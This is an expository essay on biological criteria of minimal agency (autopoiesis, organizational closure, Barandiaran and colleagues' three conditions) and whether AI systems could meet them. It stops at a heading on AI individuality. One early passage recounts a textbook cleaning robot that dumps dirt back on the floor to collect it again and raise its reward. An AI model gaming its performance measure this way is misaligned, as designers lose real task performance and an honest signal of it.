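# Biological criteria of minimal agency and whether AI systems can meet them

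## The biological tradition behind the criteria

Minimal agency is the least that a system must have to count as acting at all, with or without beliefs, language or consciousness. Most philosophers of action take an adult human as the standard agent and define an action as behaviour caused by the agent's desires and beliefs. Two related schools begin with the living cell instead. Enactivists hold that mind grows out of a living body's interactions with its surroundings, and organizational theorists study how the parts of an organism keep one another in existence. Both schools require an agent to produce and maintain itself as an individual, be a source of its interactions with the world, and regulate those interactions by norms that come from its own need to keep existing. In artificial intelligence (AI), the word "agent" has a much looser meaning and covers almost any program that takes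 in data and responds to it.

### Cases that the ordinary notion leaves open

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from four cases: a small wheeled robot (a Khepera) driving around an arena, a protocell (a simple chemical precursor of a living cell) pumping ions out through its membrane, a bird gliding on the wind, and a person with Parkinson's disease having a tremor.

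The everyday notion of an agent gives no rule for sorting these cases. The robot moves under its own power, but somebody else built it and decided what it was for. The ion pump looks like plain chemistry, yet it helps maintain the protocell. The wind supplies most of the energy for the glide while the bird makes slight corrections with its wings, so a test based on the source of the energy would attribute the glide to the wind. The energy and movement of the tremor both come from the person's own body, but we don't count the tremor as something the person does.

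AI has definitions that would settle such cases quickly. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's widely used textbook, applies the word to whatever we can view as using sensors to take in its surroundings and actuators, such as motors, to act on them. For a piece of software, keystrokes and network packets are sensory input, and writing a file is an action. Even a pocket calculator fits, since one can view it as choosing to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =". Russell and Norvig accept this. They offer the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not to divide the world into agents and everything else, and they object only that describing a calculator this way would hardly help anyone understand it. In their account, goals come from a performance measure that the designer picks. If the designer of a cleaning robot rewards it for the amount of dirt it collects, the robot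 can score well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again. The designer fixes this by writing a better measure.

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) wanted a sharper distinction between agents and programs. They pointed out that if "environment" means whatever supplies input and receives output, Russell and Norvig's wording makes every program an agent. Their own definition requires a system to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and to act in ways that affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails because it runs once and its output doesn't normally change its later input. A spell checker that corrects text while the user types might pass. A thermostat and a bacterium both pass, which Franklin and Graesser attribute to the strange results that occur at the extremes of a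 definition.

Franklin and Graesser count an agenda as a system's "own" even when the goals were "designed in by some other agent", so the phrase can't separate the thermostat from the bacterium. By contrast, Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, allows a programmed robot only a kind of pseudo-agency because its designer imposed the goal, though he leaves open whether engineers could ever design real agency. Barandiaran and colleagues object more generally that most definitions of this type rely on "sensing", "perception", "action" and "goal" without explaining them. Defining agents as things that act doesn't help someone decide whether the robot is an agent, because they would first need to know whether its movements are actions. Russell and Norvig's definition can still serve its purpose of helping engineers design programs, but it can't show what the robot and the bacterium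 have in common, if anything.

### From Kant to autopoiesis

The biological answer descends from an idea in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant held that an organism is a natural purpose, meaning a thing that is both cause and effect of itself. A tree, for example, grows leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. In a clock, one wheel drives another, but no wheel makes or repairs another, and the parts are together because a clockmaker put them there.

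Kant held that people who study living things need the concept of a natural purpose, but that it gives them no knowledge of a purpose at work in the organism itself. He called the concept regulative rather than constitutive. He thought it absurd for humans to hope for another Newton who would explain a blade of grass by natural laws that no design had ordered, but also presumptuous to claim that nature contains no hidden mechanism that could produce the grass.

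Biologists later adopted half of Kant's position. They spoke "as if" organisms had purposes, on the understanding that they could always replace such talk with a description of mechanisms and natural selection. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argue that this misreads Kant, who never claimed that mechanism was the reality behind the appearance of purpose. They also distinguish two senses of "teleology". The first is the apparent design of organisms, which Darwin explained by selection. The second is the purposiveness of a living thing in keeping itself going, which they call intrinsic teleology and regard as a real feature of organisms. This claim is much stronger than Kant's, and a sceptic can accept the whole account of circular causation and still say that biologists read the purpose into organisms.

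Weber and Varela's reply draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who worked out his view of metabolism from the early 1950s. A stone persists because nothing disturbs it, but an organism constantly exchanges its matter for new matter, so its identity over time can't be the identity of its material. Its organization lasts, and only because the organism keeps doing something. Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal", in a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote. He also held that an artefact stays the same thing over time because people remember it and treat it as the same, whereas the identity of a living thing is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". His argument is weaker where he uses our inner experience of being alive as a guide to what other organisms are, which Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward objected in 2016 amounts to anthropomorphism. The point about metabolism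 doesn't depend on that experience, because anyone can check from outside that an organism's matter turns over.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela reached a similar picture independently in the early 1970s. They called it autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a system's processes make the components and the boundary that keep those processes going. They meant it as a theory of what living things are, and at first excluded purpose from it. Varela later changed his mind, as a handout from the Oxford Philosophical Society notes, and said so in his paper with Weber. Others built models of minimal life at about the same time, including Tibor Gánti's "chemoton" and Stuart Kauffman's networks of molecules that catalyse one another's production.

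### One cell

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives a schematic protocell small enough to follow by hand. It has three reactions:

A → B + W
B → C + M
C + F → 2A

F is food from outside and W is waste. M molecules assemble into a membrane around the mixture. One turn of the loop converts one A and one F into two A, one W and one M, so the cell gains an A and a piece of membrane.

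This cell exists far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which a mixture undergoes no further net change. Its loop runs only while food comes in and waste goes out. If that flow stops, the mixture settles into equilibrium and the cell ceases to exist. Tornadoes also need a flow to sustain them, as do Bénard cells, the regular convection patterns that form in a thin layer of liquid heated from below, so being far from equilibrium is not enough for agency. Barandiaran gives two reasons for excluding such systems. A tornado can do nothing to keep itself going when the weather changes. And a simple convection pattern has no parts with different roles, since every molecule contributes in the same way, while B, M and the other parts of the protocell each contribute something different.

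The membrane needs B to supply M. B needs A, A needs C and food, and A, B and C all need the membrane, because without it they would drift apart and become too dilute to react. This mutual dependence is organizational closure: each process in the network is sustained by others in the network. A network with closure can still need things from outside, as this one needs food, which it does nothing to produce.

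The membrane also decays. If B yields M too slowly, the membrane falls apart faster than the loop can rebuild it. If the membrane lets food in too fast, the cell bursts, and if it lets food in too slowly, the reactions run down. The limits within which the cell can carry on are its viability conditions, and most writers in the tradition look to these for norms. The cell is also precarious, meaning that its processes would run down if the network stopped sustaining them. A robot with a flat battery is not precarious in this sense, because it keeps its chassis, wiring and program until somebody charges it.

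A protocell that only ran its loop would survive in steady surroundings and die when they changed. One that adjusts what crosses its membrane as conditions change has begun to do something about its own survival, a capacity known as adaptivity. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as an autonomous organization that adjusts its exchanges with the environment in this way. On their account, the ion pump's activity is a candidate for an action because of what it does for the system that builds the pump.

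### What "autonomy" means

In 1979 Varela extended the idea beyond the chemistry of cells and called it autonomy, which in this literature means organizational closure under precarious conditions. This definition doesn't mention molecules, so Barandiaran and colleagues can allow the interdependent processes to be chemical reactions, large-scale patterns of brain activity, loops of perceiving and moving, or social habits. They hold that being alive, in conditions that call for regulation, is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, whose work they build on, had tied autonomy to metabolism and biological organization. This old disagreement affects which AI systems could qualify. If autonomy requires metabolism, no existing computer is a candidate, but if closure and precariousness are enough, the answer depends on how the particular system works.

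Moreno and Matteo Mossio later wrote *Biological Autonomy* (2015), the main statement of the organizational school. Its central claim is that closure explains function. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but only the pumping helps maintain the body that maintains the heart, so pumping is the heart's function. On this view, agency belongs to the functions that govern an organism's exchanges with its environment. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a critical study, presents this as where the school breaks with Kant, who faced a conflict between mechanism and purpose. The organizational theorists treat both as parts of one causal network, in which purpose consists in self-maintenance.

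AI engineers use "autonomy" to mean operation without human supervision. A system can be autonomous in this sense but not in Varela's, or the reverse. A bacterium in a laboratory dish depends on a technician for food and warmth but is fully autonomous in Varela's sense. A thermostat may run unsupervised for twenty years but lacks this kind of autonomy, because nothing it does repairs or replaces any part of it. Russell and Norvig refine the engineering sense: a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of what it perceives. They describe a sphex wasp that drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to fetch it. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a little during the check, she drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. By Russell and Norvig's measure, she has less autonomy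 than a robot vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt collects, but by Varela's she has more.

### The parts of a language model

The AI systems that people now most often call agents are built around a large language model. A language model is a neural network, and trained networks of the same design differ in their weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a network turns input into output. The weights are stored in files, which an operator can copy to run many copies of the model at once.

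The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the computer runs the tokens so far through the network and obtains a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, so a long answer takes thousands of passes. The weights stay the same throughout. Only the growing text and some stored intermediate results, which the computer could recompute from the text, carry over from one pass to the next. The context window limits how many tokens the model can take into account at once, and anything outside it has no effect on the next token unless a program puts it back.

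Weights get their values in training. Developers first show the network very large amounts of text and compute a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted each next token. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. In later stages, developers often use a reward instead. The model produces whole answers, and a human rater, another model or an automatic test scores them. The algorithm then changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developers choose both the loss and the reward. No training takes place in ordinary use.

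A model alone only produces text. To have it carry out tasks, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it memory, tools and a loop to work in. If the task is to repair a program, the model writes a command to run the tests, the scaffold executes it and adds the result to the context window, and the model writes a correction. This repeats until the tests pass or the scaffold reaches a limit. Notes in a file can preserve information that no longer fits in the context window. The model and scaffold together easily meet Franklin and Graesser's definition, because the system keeps running over time, its output changes what it reads next, and it has a goal, though one given to it by someone else. When the task is over, the loop stops and the model's weights are unchanged.

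## The three conditions and the definition that unites them

Barandiaran and colleagues begin with a description of agency they expect nobody to dispute: a system does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. They draw three conditions from it and hold that meeting all three is necessary and sufficient for minimal agency.

The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its environment by its own activity. A "workplace" made up of a pen, a lamp and a computer doesn't meet this condition, because those objects form a unit only when somebody finds it useful to group them.

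Interactional asymmetry concerns coupling, the mutual influence between a system and its environment. Even a stone warming in the sun is coupled to its surroundings. An agent must also modulate its coupling, which means changing some of the conditions of the interaction. It need not do this all the time, and in the extreme case it need only be able to end the coupling.

The normativity condition requires this modulation to be subject to norms that the system itself generates, not norms that a designer or observer applies to it. A norm, in this sense, is something a system can fail to meet, as when a cell fails to recover from a disturbance. The law of gravitation isn't a norm for a planet, because a planet can't fail to follow it.

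### Five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five interactions:

| Interaction | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No: the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes: it produces its own membrane | No: its organization doesn't cause the flow | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
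| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes: the body maintains itself | Yes: the movement comes from the body | No: it answers to no norm of the person's own | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes: it maintains and repairs itself | No: the mother drives the interaction | Yes: warmth keeps the kitten's temperature viable | No |
| Bacterium climbing a nutrient gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

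In the osmosis and kitten examples, only interactional asymmetry is missing. In passive osmosis, water crosses the membrane because of a difference in concentration, and the cell may be better off without having done anything. The kitten also benefits from something it doesn't bring about, as does a patient during an operation. The tremor lacks only normativity, since the person's own body produces the movement but the movement serves nothing.

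No case can fail only the individuality condition. Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition of the other two, because without an individual, nothing can be the source of an interaction or have a norm. This leaves five possible patterns of yes and no instead of eight. Four are in the table. A cell that bursts because too much water has flowed in would be an example of the fifth, since it is an individual but neither controls the flow nor benefits from it.

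The verdicts apply to interactions, not to kinds of thing. A kitten isn't an agent with respect to being warmed, but it may well be one when it crawls towards its mother.

Two of the entries are open to question. The kitten gets a "yes" for normativity only on a weak reading, where an interaction qualifies if it happens to satisfy a norm set by the system's organization. Elsewhere in the paper, normativity involves actively regulating an interaction, which the kitten doesn't do. On that stronger reading, the kitten and the osmotic cell each fail two conditions, so they are no longer examples of failing asymmetry alone. The tremor entry is doubtful for a similar reason. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent acts as a whole and isn't driven by an isolated mechanism inside it, but a tremor looks very much like the product of one. The same systems still count as agents, but the conditions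 overlap more than the separate columns suggest.

The bacterium passes because it regulates its own movement in a way that feeds its metabolism. It changes how often its flagella, the rotating filaments that propel it, switch direction, so it tends to drift towards food. Biologists call this chemotaxis. The bacterium detects only a concentration that rises and falls over time as it swims, which we describe as a gradient in space. The table specifies chemotaxis that depends on metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify a reflex, which may help an organism even though its mechanism runs independently of the rest of the body.

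### A generative definition

The three conditions are already enough for sorting cases, but Barandiaran and colleagues want a "generative" definition, meaning one that describes a kind of organization that would produce all three properties by itself. This is like defining a disease by the process that causes its symptoms, which explains why the symptoms occur together, rather than by the symptoms themselves. Deciding whether a system is an agent therefore requires finding out how its internal processes depend on one another, not just watching its behaviour.

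In their definition, a system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if it meets two requirements:

1. S is an open autonomous system in E.
   - (a) S is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. Cut off from the network, any of these processes would tend to run down.
   - (b) E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects.
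   - (c) S depends on certain conditions, which S itself specifies and which depend in turn on E.
2. S modulates C adaptively.
   - (a) To modulate C is to alter the constraints that determine it, where the alteration depends on S.
   - (b) The modulation is adaptive if the change in C helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

In the protocell, for example, the three reactions and the assembly of the membrane sustain one another, as clause 1(a) requires. The food supply belongs to the environment because the network uses food but does nothing to maintain the supply. Clause 1(c) covers the rate at which food can safely enter. The cell's chemistry fixes the range of rates it can survive, while the environment affects whether the actual rate falls within that range. If the membrane becomes less permeable as the inflow grows dangerous, the cell also meets the second requirement.

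Each condition is meant to follow from these clauses. Individuality comes from 1(a), since the dependence among processes settles what belongs to the system, regardless of what an observer finds convenient. Normativity comes from 1(a) and 1(c) together. A network whose processes would run down on their own, and which needs certain conditions to continue, can break down in specific ways, each corresponding to a norm. Asymmetry comes from the second requirement, because the organization that gives rise to the norms also determines how the coupling changes. The system's actions therefore help to keep the system in existence. Barandiaran and colleagues add that the definition isn't circular, since words such as "process", "depend" and "constraint" don't presuppose agency.

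The definition gives the same verdicts as the table. The gas fails 1(a), osmosis and the kitten fail 2(a), and the tremor fails 2(b).

The derivation of normativity has a gap, however. The clauses guarantee that some outcomes are better than others for the system and that its modulation contributes to a better one, but not that the system modulates the coupling because the outcome is better. A lucky side effect could therefore satisfy them. Barandiaran and colleagues partly concede this by listing as an open question how a system can be sensitive to norms that arise from its organization as a whole. In a footnote, they also say that the clauses implicitly require the modulation to emerge from the whole system. A subsystem that regulated everything else by a fixed norm of its own would in effect be an external constraint on the agent.

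### Why life is sufficient but not necessary

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency because a living thing needs a constant supply of matter and energy and is easily damaged, so it eventually has to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. The proviso that conditions must call for regulation allows for a simple cell in perfectly steady surroundings, which could meet the first requirement without ever meeting the second.

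An agent doesn't have to be alive on their account, because clause 1(a) doesn't require the processes to be chemical. They use metabolism as a clear illustration of how the conditions can arise. They expect most natural agents to contain several self-sustaining networks at once, including metabolic, immune, neural and social ones. An animal might then regulate its behaviour to preserve a habit, even if the habit doesn't help it survive. They call this avenue "almost unexplored" and see an opportunity in it for robotics.

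This allows for the possibility of a non-living agent, but the paper doesn't identify one. It also sets a demanding standard. The system's identity must be at risk at the level where the supposed agency occurs, and both the norm and the compensation for departures from it must come from within the system. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimizes a function that someone else has fixed.

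### Rival biological definitions

Stuart Kauffman, whose networks of mutually catalysing molecules belong to the same tradition, defined an agent in 2000 as a system that "can act on its own behalf in an environment". On its face, this definition is open to the circularity objection that Barandiaran and colleagues raise against others. But Kauffman also explained in physical terms what acting on one's own behalf involves, which Barandiaran describes as a cycle of work and constraint. In a steam engine, the cylinder constrains the expanding steam so that it pushes the piston, but the engine's work doesn't help build the cylinder. A cell uses energy to build structures such as its membrane, and these structures channel further energy into useful work. The 2009 definition keeps the idea of such a cycle but drops the emphasis on energy, an emphasis that would make it hard to count the gliding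 bird's flight as an action.

Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, who tied autonomy to metabolism, published their definition in the same year. As Barandiaran and colleagues report it, a minimal autonomous agent is a chemical system that actively constrains its own boundary conditions to maintain itself. Their simplest example is a cell that pumps ions against a concentration gradient. Applying this definition would probably give the same result as the 2009 one for all five cases in the table, and the two differ only on networks that aren't metabolic.

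One defense of the restriction is that every known network of habits runs in a living body, which supplies its energy and repairs its parts, so perhaps only the body is autonomous. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that clause 1(c) allows a system to depend on things it doesn't produce. A cell needs food and is still autonomous, so a network of habits could need a body and still be autonomous. Whether this reply works depends on whether the habits sustain one another or the body alone sustains them.

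In *Biological Autonomy*, Moreno and Mossio use "autonomous" differently again, reserving it for systems that have closure and are also adaptive agents. On their usage, every autonomous system is alive. A disagreement about whether a non-living system could be "autonomous" can therefore be partly about what the word means.

### Does an agent have to anticipate?

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) set a higher threshold for agency in *A Matter of Time*, which distinguishes four properties. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that keep it going, and goal-directed if it tends to maintain or recover the conditions for its survival. It becomes an agent when it modulates its coupling with the environment through an "endogenous anticipatory structure", an internal organization that the system produces and maintains, and that selects among possible interactions based on what may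 happen next. Open-endedness further requires the system to change the range of things it can sense, do and need.

Their argument about anticipation starts from the fact that the parts of a living system act, decay and get replaced at different speeds. An enzyme may act in a fraction of a second but last for hours, so what the cell built earlier constrains what it can do later. If the cell also builds its own machinery for sensing and responding, it can use present signals and traces of its past to prepare for a disturbance that hasn't fully developed. By anticipation they mean this kind of preparation, which doesn't require conscious foresight or a separate prediction module. A thermostat can't qualify, because its designers chose its sensor, target and means of control.

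López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a test with two measurements. An experimenter first predicts the system's future viability from its surroundings and immediate reactions, which gives a prediction loss L₀. The experimenter then adds the internal variables that supposedly do the anticipating, which gives a second loss L₁. The predictive gain is L₀ − L₁. For the second measurement, the experimenter disrupts those variables and records how far the system's survival-promoting behaviour declines, controlling for general damage and lost energy. The test needs both measurements because variables that improve prediction could be mere correlates, and disrupting ordinary feedback could also reduce the behaviour. The test is still a proposal, and López-Díaz and Gershenson call their whole set of measures preliminary.

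They justify the higher threshold partly by criticizing the 2009 paper, which they group with the work of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby as an approach that identifies agency with goal-directedness or adaptive self-stabilization. They argue that persistence and the tendency to return to a preferred state are "too permissive as sufficient conditions", because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour.

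This criticism is mostly unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, who never treat stability as sufficient for agency. A thermostat fails clause 1(a) because its parts don't run down when separated. López-Díaz and Gershenson also warn against ascribing agency wherever an observer can pick out a preferred state, but Barandiaran and colleagues reject observer-assigned norms just as firmly.

The hurricane is harder to dismiss because its winds increase evaporation from the sea, and the vapour releases heat as it condenses, which helps drive the winds. A literal reader of the 2009 clauses could say that the storm alters its coupling with the sea in a way that maintains its own processes. Those clauses don't require parts with different roles, as Barandiaran later did, and he describes supercell thunderstorms as intermediate cases that do have such parts. The main weakness is the notion of modulation.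 Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides whether a change counts as a modulation of the coupling or just as part of it. A sharper account of modulation might exclude the storm without appealing to anticipation.

The two definitions differ on a protocell that pumps out ions only after their concentration has risen. It is an agent on the 2009 definition, but seems to be merely goal-directed on the 2026 one. It is less clear whether any actual organism meets the first definition but not the second. On the 2009 definition, an action can correct an imbalance that doesn't yet threaten the system, and a bacterium that responds to a falling sugar concentration is reacting before it starves. If that counts as anticipation, the bacterium is an agent on both definitions.

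## What makes a system an individual

Barandiaran and colleagues claim that clause 1(a) of their definition gives "an objective criterion" for distinguishing a system from the processes around it. They want one because relying on an observer leads to a regress. If an agent is a unit only because an observer groups its parts together, something must also make the observer a unit, and a second observer would need the same explanation. A physical bond between the parts isn't enough either. Gravity holds planets in their orbits, but astronomers decide by convention what to count as one planetary system.

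Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, give the example of a bacterium in a Petri dish. A biologist can study one part of the bacterium or the whole dish, but Stapleton and Froese think only the bacterium marks itself off from the rest, and that it does so regardless of what the biologist studies. Organizational closure should explain how it does this.

### Five processes

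Suppose a biologist finds five processes, and an arrow means that one process enables another:

A → B → C → A
D → A
C → E

In *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, Brown and Vittadello (2024) draw such an arrow only if removing the first process would stop the second and the two interact during some period. A tree that drops a seed doesn't directly enable the seedling that sprouts after rain weeks later, because the two processes never overlap in time.

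A, B and C each depend on one of the three and enable another. D enables A but depends on none of the others, while E depends on C but enables none of them. The definition of the system can therefore leave out D and E and include only A, B and C. Leaving out B as well would remove the support for C, and in turn for A. In the protocell, D corresponds to the food supply and E to the spread of waste through the water outside. Similarly, the alcohol that yeast gives off isn't part of the yeast, even if a brewer cares only about the alcohol.

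### Two loops and a one-way link

If we replace D and E with a second loop, P → Q → R → P, and add a single link from C to P, the second loop needs the first but does nothing for it, as a barnacle needs the whale it lives on.

All six processes pass clause 1(a) as written, since each depends on another and enables another. But A, B and C also pass by themselves, as do P, Q and R, so the clause doesn't settle which of the three sets is the individual. Brown and Vittadello prove that, in general, a network meets the "depends on one, enables one" rule exactly when every process in it lies either on a loop or on a one-way path from one loop to another. A process on such a path counts as part of the system even though it belongs to no loop.

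The obvious repair is to require mutual reachability, which means that one can follow the arrows from any process in the system to any other and back. There is a route from A to P but none from P to A, so the whale and the barnacle count as two systems. The system must also be the largest set that meets this requirement, or every small loop inside an organism would be an individual too. Barandiaran and colleagues probably intend something like this, since they call the processes "interdependent" and exclude from the system anything that doesn't depend on it in turn. But the requirement is missing from their numbered clause and should be added.

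Brown and Vittadello narrow the rule differently. They call a closed network strictly closed if no smaller part of it is closed, and prove that every such network is a single loop. This definition suits their purpose of comparing models of the cell, but it can't identify organisms. In the protocell, the reaction that makes membrane molecules and the assembly of the membrane sustain each other in a smaller closed loop, so the whole cell would not be strictly closed.

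### Closure of constraints

A candle flame also satisfies mutual reachability. Its heat vaporizes wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces heat, forming the same loop as A, B and C. Brown and Vittadello list candles, tornadoes and the water cycle among the systems that close their processes in this way. These systems organize themselves, in that a pattern forms and persists without anyone directing it, but few people would call them individuals in the sense that a bacterium is one.

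Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, therefore look for closure among constraints instead of processes. Given a process that turns A into B, something C is a constraint on that process at a timescale τ if and only if:

1. at τ, the process has a different effect on B when C influences it than when C doesn't; and
2. the aspects of C that make this difference stay the same through the process at τ.

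An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction and is unchanged at the end of it. It is a constraint only on the timescale of the whole reaction, because it changes on a shorter timescale as it binds to the molecules it works on, and decays on a longer one. Blood vessels are a constraint on the flow of oxygen, since they carry it close to every cell when it would otherwise diffuse, and their shape stays the same while the blood circulates. Their shape does change over months, as the body grows new vessels.

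Because constraints decay, something has to replace them. One constraint depends on another if the second constrains a process that produces the relevant aspects of the first. Enzymes, for example, depend on ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, and on the messenger RNA that the ribosomes read. The dependence is direct if no further process comes between the two. A set of constraints is closed if:

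1. each constraint depends directly on at least one other in the set;
2. at least one other constraint in the set depends on it; and
3. the set can't be split into two closed sets.

Closure always involves several timescales. A constraint can't stay unchanged on the timescale on which it is being produced, so it must act on a different one. In a simple loop, each constraint is produced on the timescale on which its neighbour acts, so the differences between acting and production times must add up to zero around the loop. At least one constraint therefore acts faster than it is produced, and at least one acts more slowly. Many enzymes act faster than they are produced. Montévil and Mossio's example of a constraint that acts more slowly is alkaline phosphatase, a protein that controls bone mineralization, which takes longer than producing the protein.

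This definition excludes the water cycle. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another, but none acts as a constraint on the rest, and the cycle doesn't produce the ground or the sun that shape it. The definition also seems to exclude the candle. The wick constrains the burning, but a candlemaker produced it and the flame uses it up. The flame arguably maintains one constraint, the rising current of hot air that draws in fresh oxygen, but closure requires at least two constraints that depend on each other. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether some more complex non-living systems might qualify.

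The third condition rules out the whale and the barnacle as a single individual, because their six processes, treated as constraints, split into two closed sets. But it isn't equivalent to mutual reachability. If the link contains an extra constraint X, so that C → X → P, then X enables nothing in the first loop and depends on nothing in the second, so neither loop would stay closed if X joined it. The seven constraints therefore pass the test because they can't be split into two closed sets, even though P, Q and R still do nothing for A, B and C. The condition also wrongly excludes two loops that fully support each other, because they can be split. Mutual reachability handles both cases correctly and could replace the third condition.

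### What the observer still decides

Brown and Vittadello raise a problem for the claim that closure is objective. They describe a chemical network in which reaction 1 enables reaction 2, which enables reaction 3, forming a chain without a loop. But if a modeller treats reactions 1 and 3 as a single process, that process and reaction 2 enable each other, so the network is closed. They conclude that closure is partly a matter of perspective, and regard this as useful because it shows where two models of the same system differ.

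They also provide a way to limit the damage. When a modeller merges processes, one can check whether every loop in the coarser graph corresponds to a loop in the finer one. Merging reactions 1 and 3 fails this check. Models of the cell do much better. Biologists have divided the cell's activities in quite different ways (one model counts protein folding as metabolism, another as assembly), but Brown and Vittadello construct a finer graph whose loops match those of both models. So although an observer chooses how to divide the processes, experiments determine which arrows exist, and a loop that remains under finer division isn't just a product of that choice.

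### Membranes and Markov blankets

Closure is different from having a physical boundary. A membrane matters to the protocell because the protocell's reactions build it and need it, whereas the gas in a balloon does nothing to produce the balloon's skin. A network could also be closed without any physical boundary, and Stapleton and Froese argue that a definition of individuality that allows for artificial agents can't require one from the outset.

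Another rival is the Markov blanket, a statistical boundary. It is a set of variables that separates those inside from those outside, in the sense that once we know the state of the blanket, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others use Markov blankets in a general theory of systems that keep themselves within a limited range of states. The definition is precise and researchers can test it on data, but it is very permissive. In a line of dominoes, once we know whether the middle one fell, knowing whether the first one fell doesn't help us predict whether the last one did. The middle domino is therefore a Markov blanket between the two ends, even though no part of the line maintains any other part.

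López-Díaz and Gershenson object that formalisms of this kind can't by themselves identify which systems produce their own boundaries. They treat Markov blankets as modelling tools to apply once the organization of a system is known. Defenders could reply that only blankets a system actively maintains should count. That would exclude the dominoes, but the criterion for individuality would then be self-maintenance, which closure is meant to define.

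### Viruses

Outside a host, a virus particle has no network of processes that depend on one another to continue. It stays as it is until something damages it, so it isn't an individual by this test.

An infected cell is a harder case. Poliovirus carries the gene for the enzyme that copies its genome, so the genome and the enzyme depend on each other. The host supports both, but neither supports the host, so the virus resembles the loop of P, Q and R. It uses the host's ribosomes, but Montévil and Mossio allow a closed system to rely on outside constraints, just as A relies on D. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen set a stricter standard. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) summarizes it as requiring an organism to make every efficient cause it needs, which roughly means every constraint. Poliovirus fails that standard because it can't make ribosomes. By Montévil and Mossio's looser standard, a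 virus can probably be an individual while it is replicating, though this wouldn't make it an agent.

### Symbionts and gut microbes

In *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement*, Reynolds and Baedke (2025) argue that research on metabolism and gut microbes challenges the ideas of self-production, autonomy and closure. They say this research emphasizes how much organisms depend on one another, and that enactivists should moderate their commitment to autopoietic theory.

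Dependence alone doesn't rule out closure, since the protocell needs food too. But the microbes also depend on us, and if the dependence runs both ways, mutual reachability puts a person and their gut bacteria into one system. Some biologists welcome this result. They call a host and its microbes together a holobiont and, according to *I've Gut A Feeling*, treat it as the privileged unit of biological organization.

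The strength of the case depends on the partners. Researchers can raise mice without any microbes, so a mouse's metabolism can keep going without gut bacteria, and most of the arrows from the bacteria to the mouse fail Brown and Vittadello's test. But many aphids rely on bacteria called *Buchnera* for amino acids that plant sap lacks, and *Buchnera* can't live outside aphids. It is unclear whether closure in such partnerships belongs to each partner or only to the partnership, a question Hernández and Vecchi (2019) raise in *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment*.

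Montévil and Mossio admit that if only the largest closed system counts, most organisms won't be individuals. To avoid this, they measure a "tendency to closure". As a small volume of space inside one of two cooperating cells grows, the number of dependencies it takes in at each step rises and peaks when the volume includes the whole cell. The number then collapses until the volume reaches the other cell, and this collapse marks a boundary.

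This gives a sensible answer for two cells side by side, but it makes individuality a matter of degree, and the count depends on how finely the modeller lists the constraints. The procedure also needs some prior idea of where the cells are, as Montévil and Mossio acknowledge.

They treat the cells in an animal's body differently. One cell in the wall of a blood vessel makes no noticeable difference to the flow of blood, so only the tissue acts as a constraint for the animal. The cell's own closure is therefore separate from the animal's and nested inside it. If individuals can be nested, anyone who calls something an agent has to say which individual they mean. The same would apply to an AI model, its scaffold and the company that runs them.

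### Swarms, colonies and human groups

A computer can simulate a flock of birds with three rules: each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity, and stays near the centre of the flock. Stapleton and Froese think such a flock might be an individual, since its pattern isn't just an observer's interpretation. They doubt that it is an agent, because its members either follow the rules and form a flock or don't, so the flock can't adapt when its survival is at risk.

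Colonies of ants, bees and termites are better candidates. Their members are too specialized to survive alone, and they use chemical markers to recognize who belongs to the colony. The colony also produces its own new members. Workers feed the queen and she lays the eggs that become new workers, so each depends on the other.

Montévil and Mossio consider a human group in which some members hunt and others cook. They deny that the group is closed in the strict sense, because the hunting helps keep its members alive only indirectly, through other processes. But they use the ant colony as an example of a closed system at a higher level, even though the food that worker ants collect also has to be digested before it supports the colony. Other dependencies in the colony may be direct enough to make the difference, but Montévil and Mossio don't show this, and they say they have no theoretical justification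 yet for requiring direct dependence. Without that requirement, the hunters and cooks would have a good claim to form an individual too.

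## Which part of an AI system could be an individual
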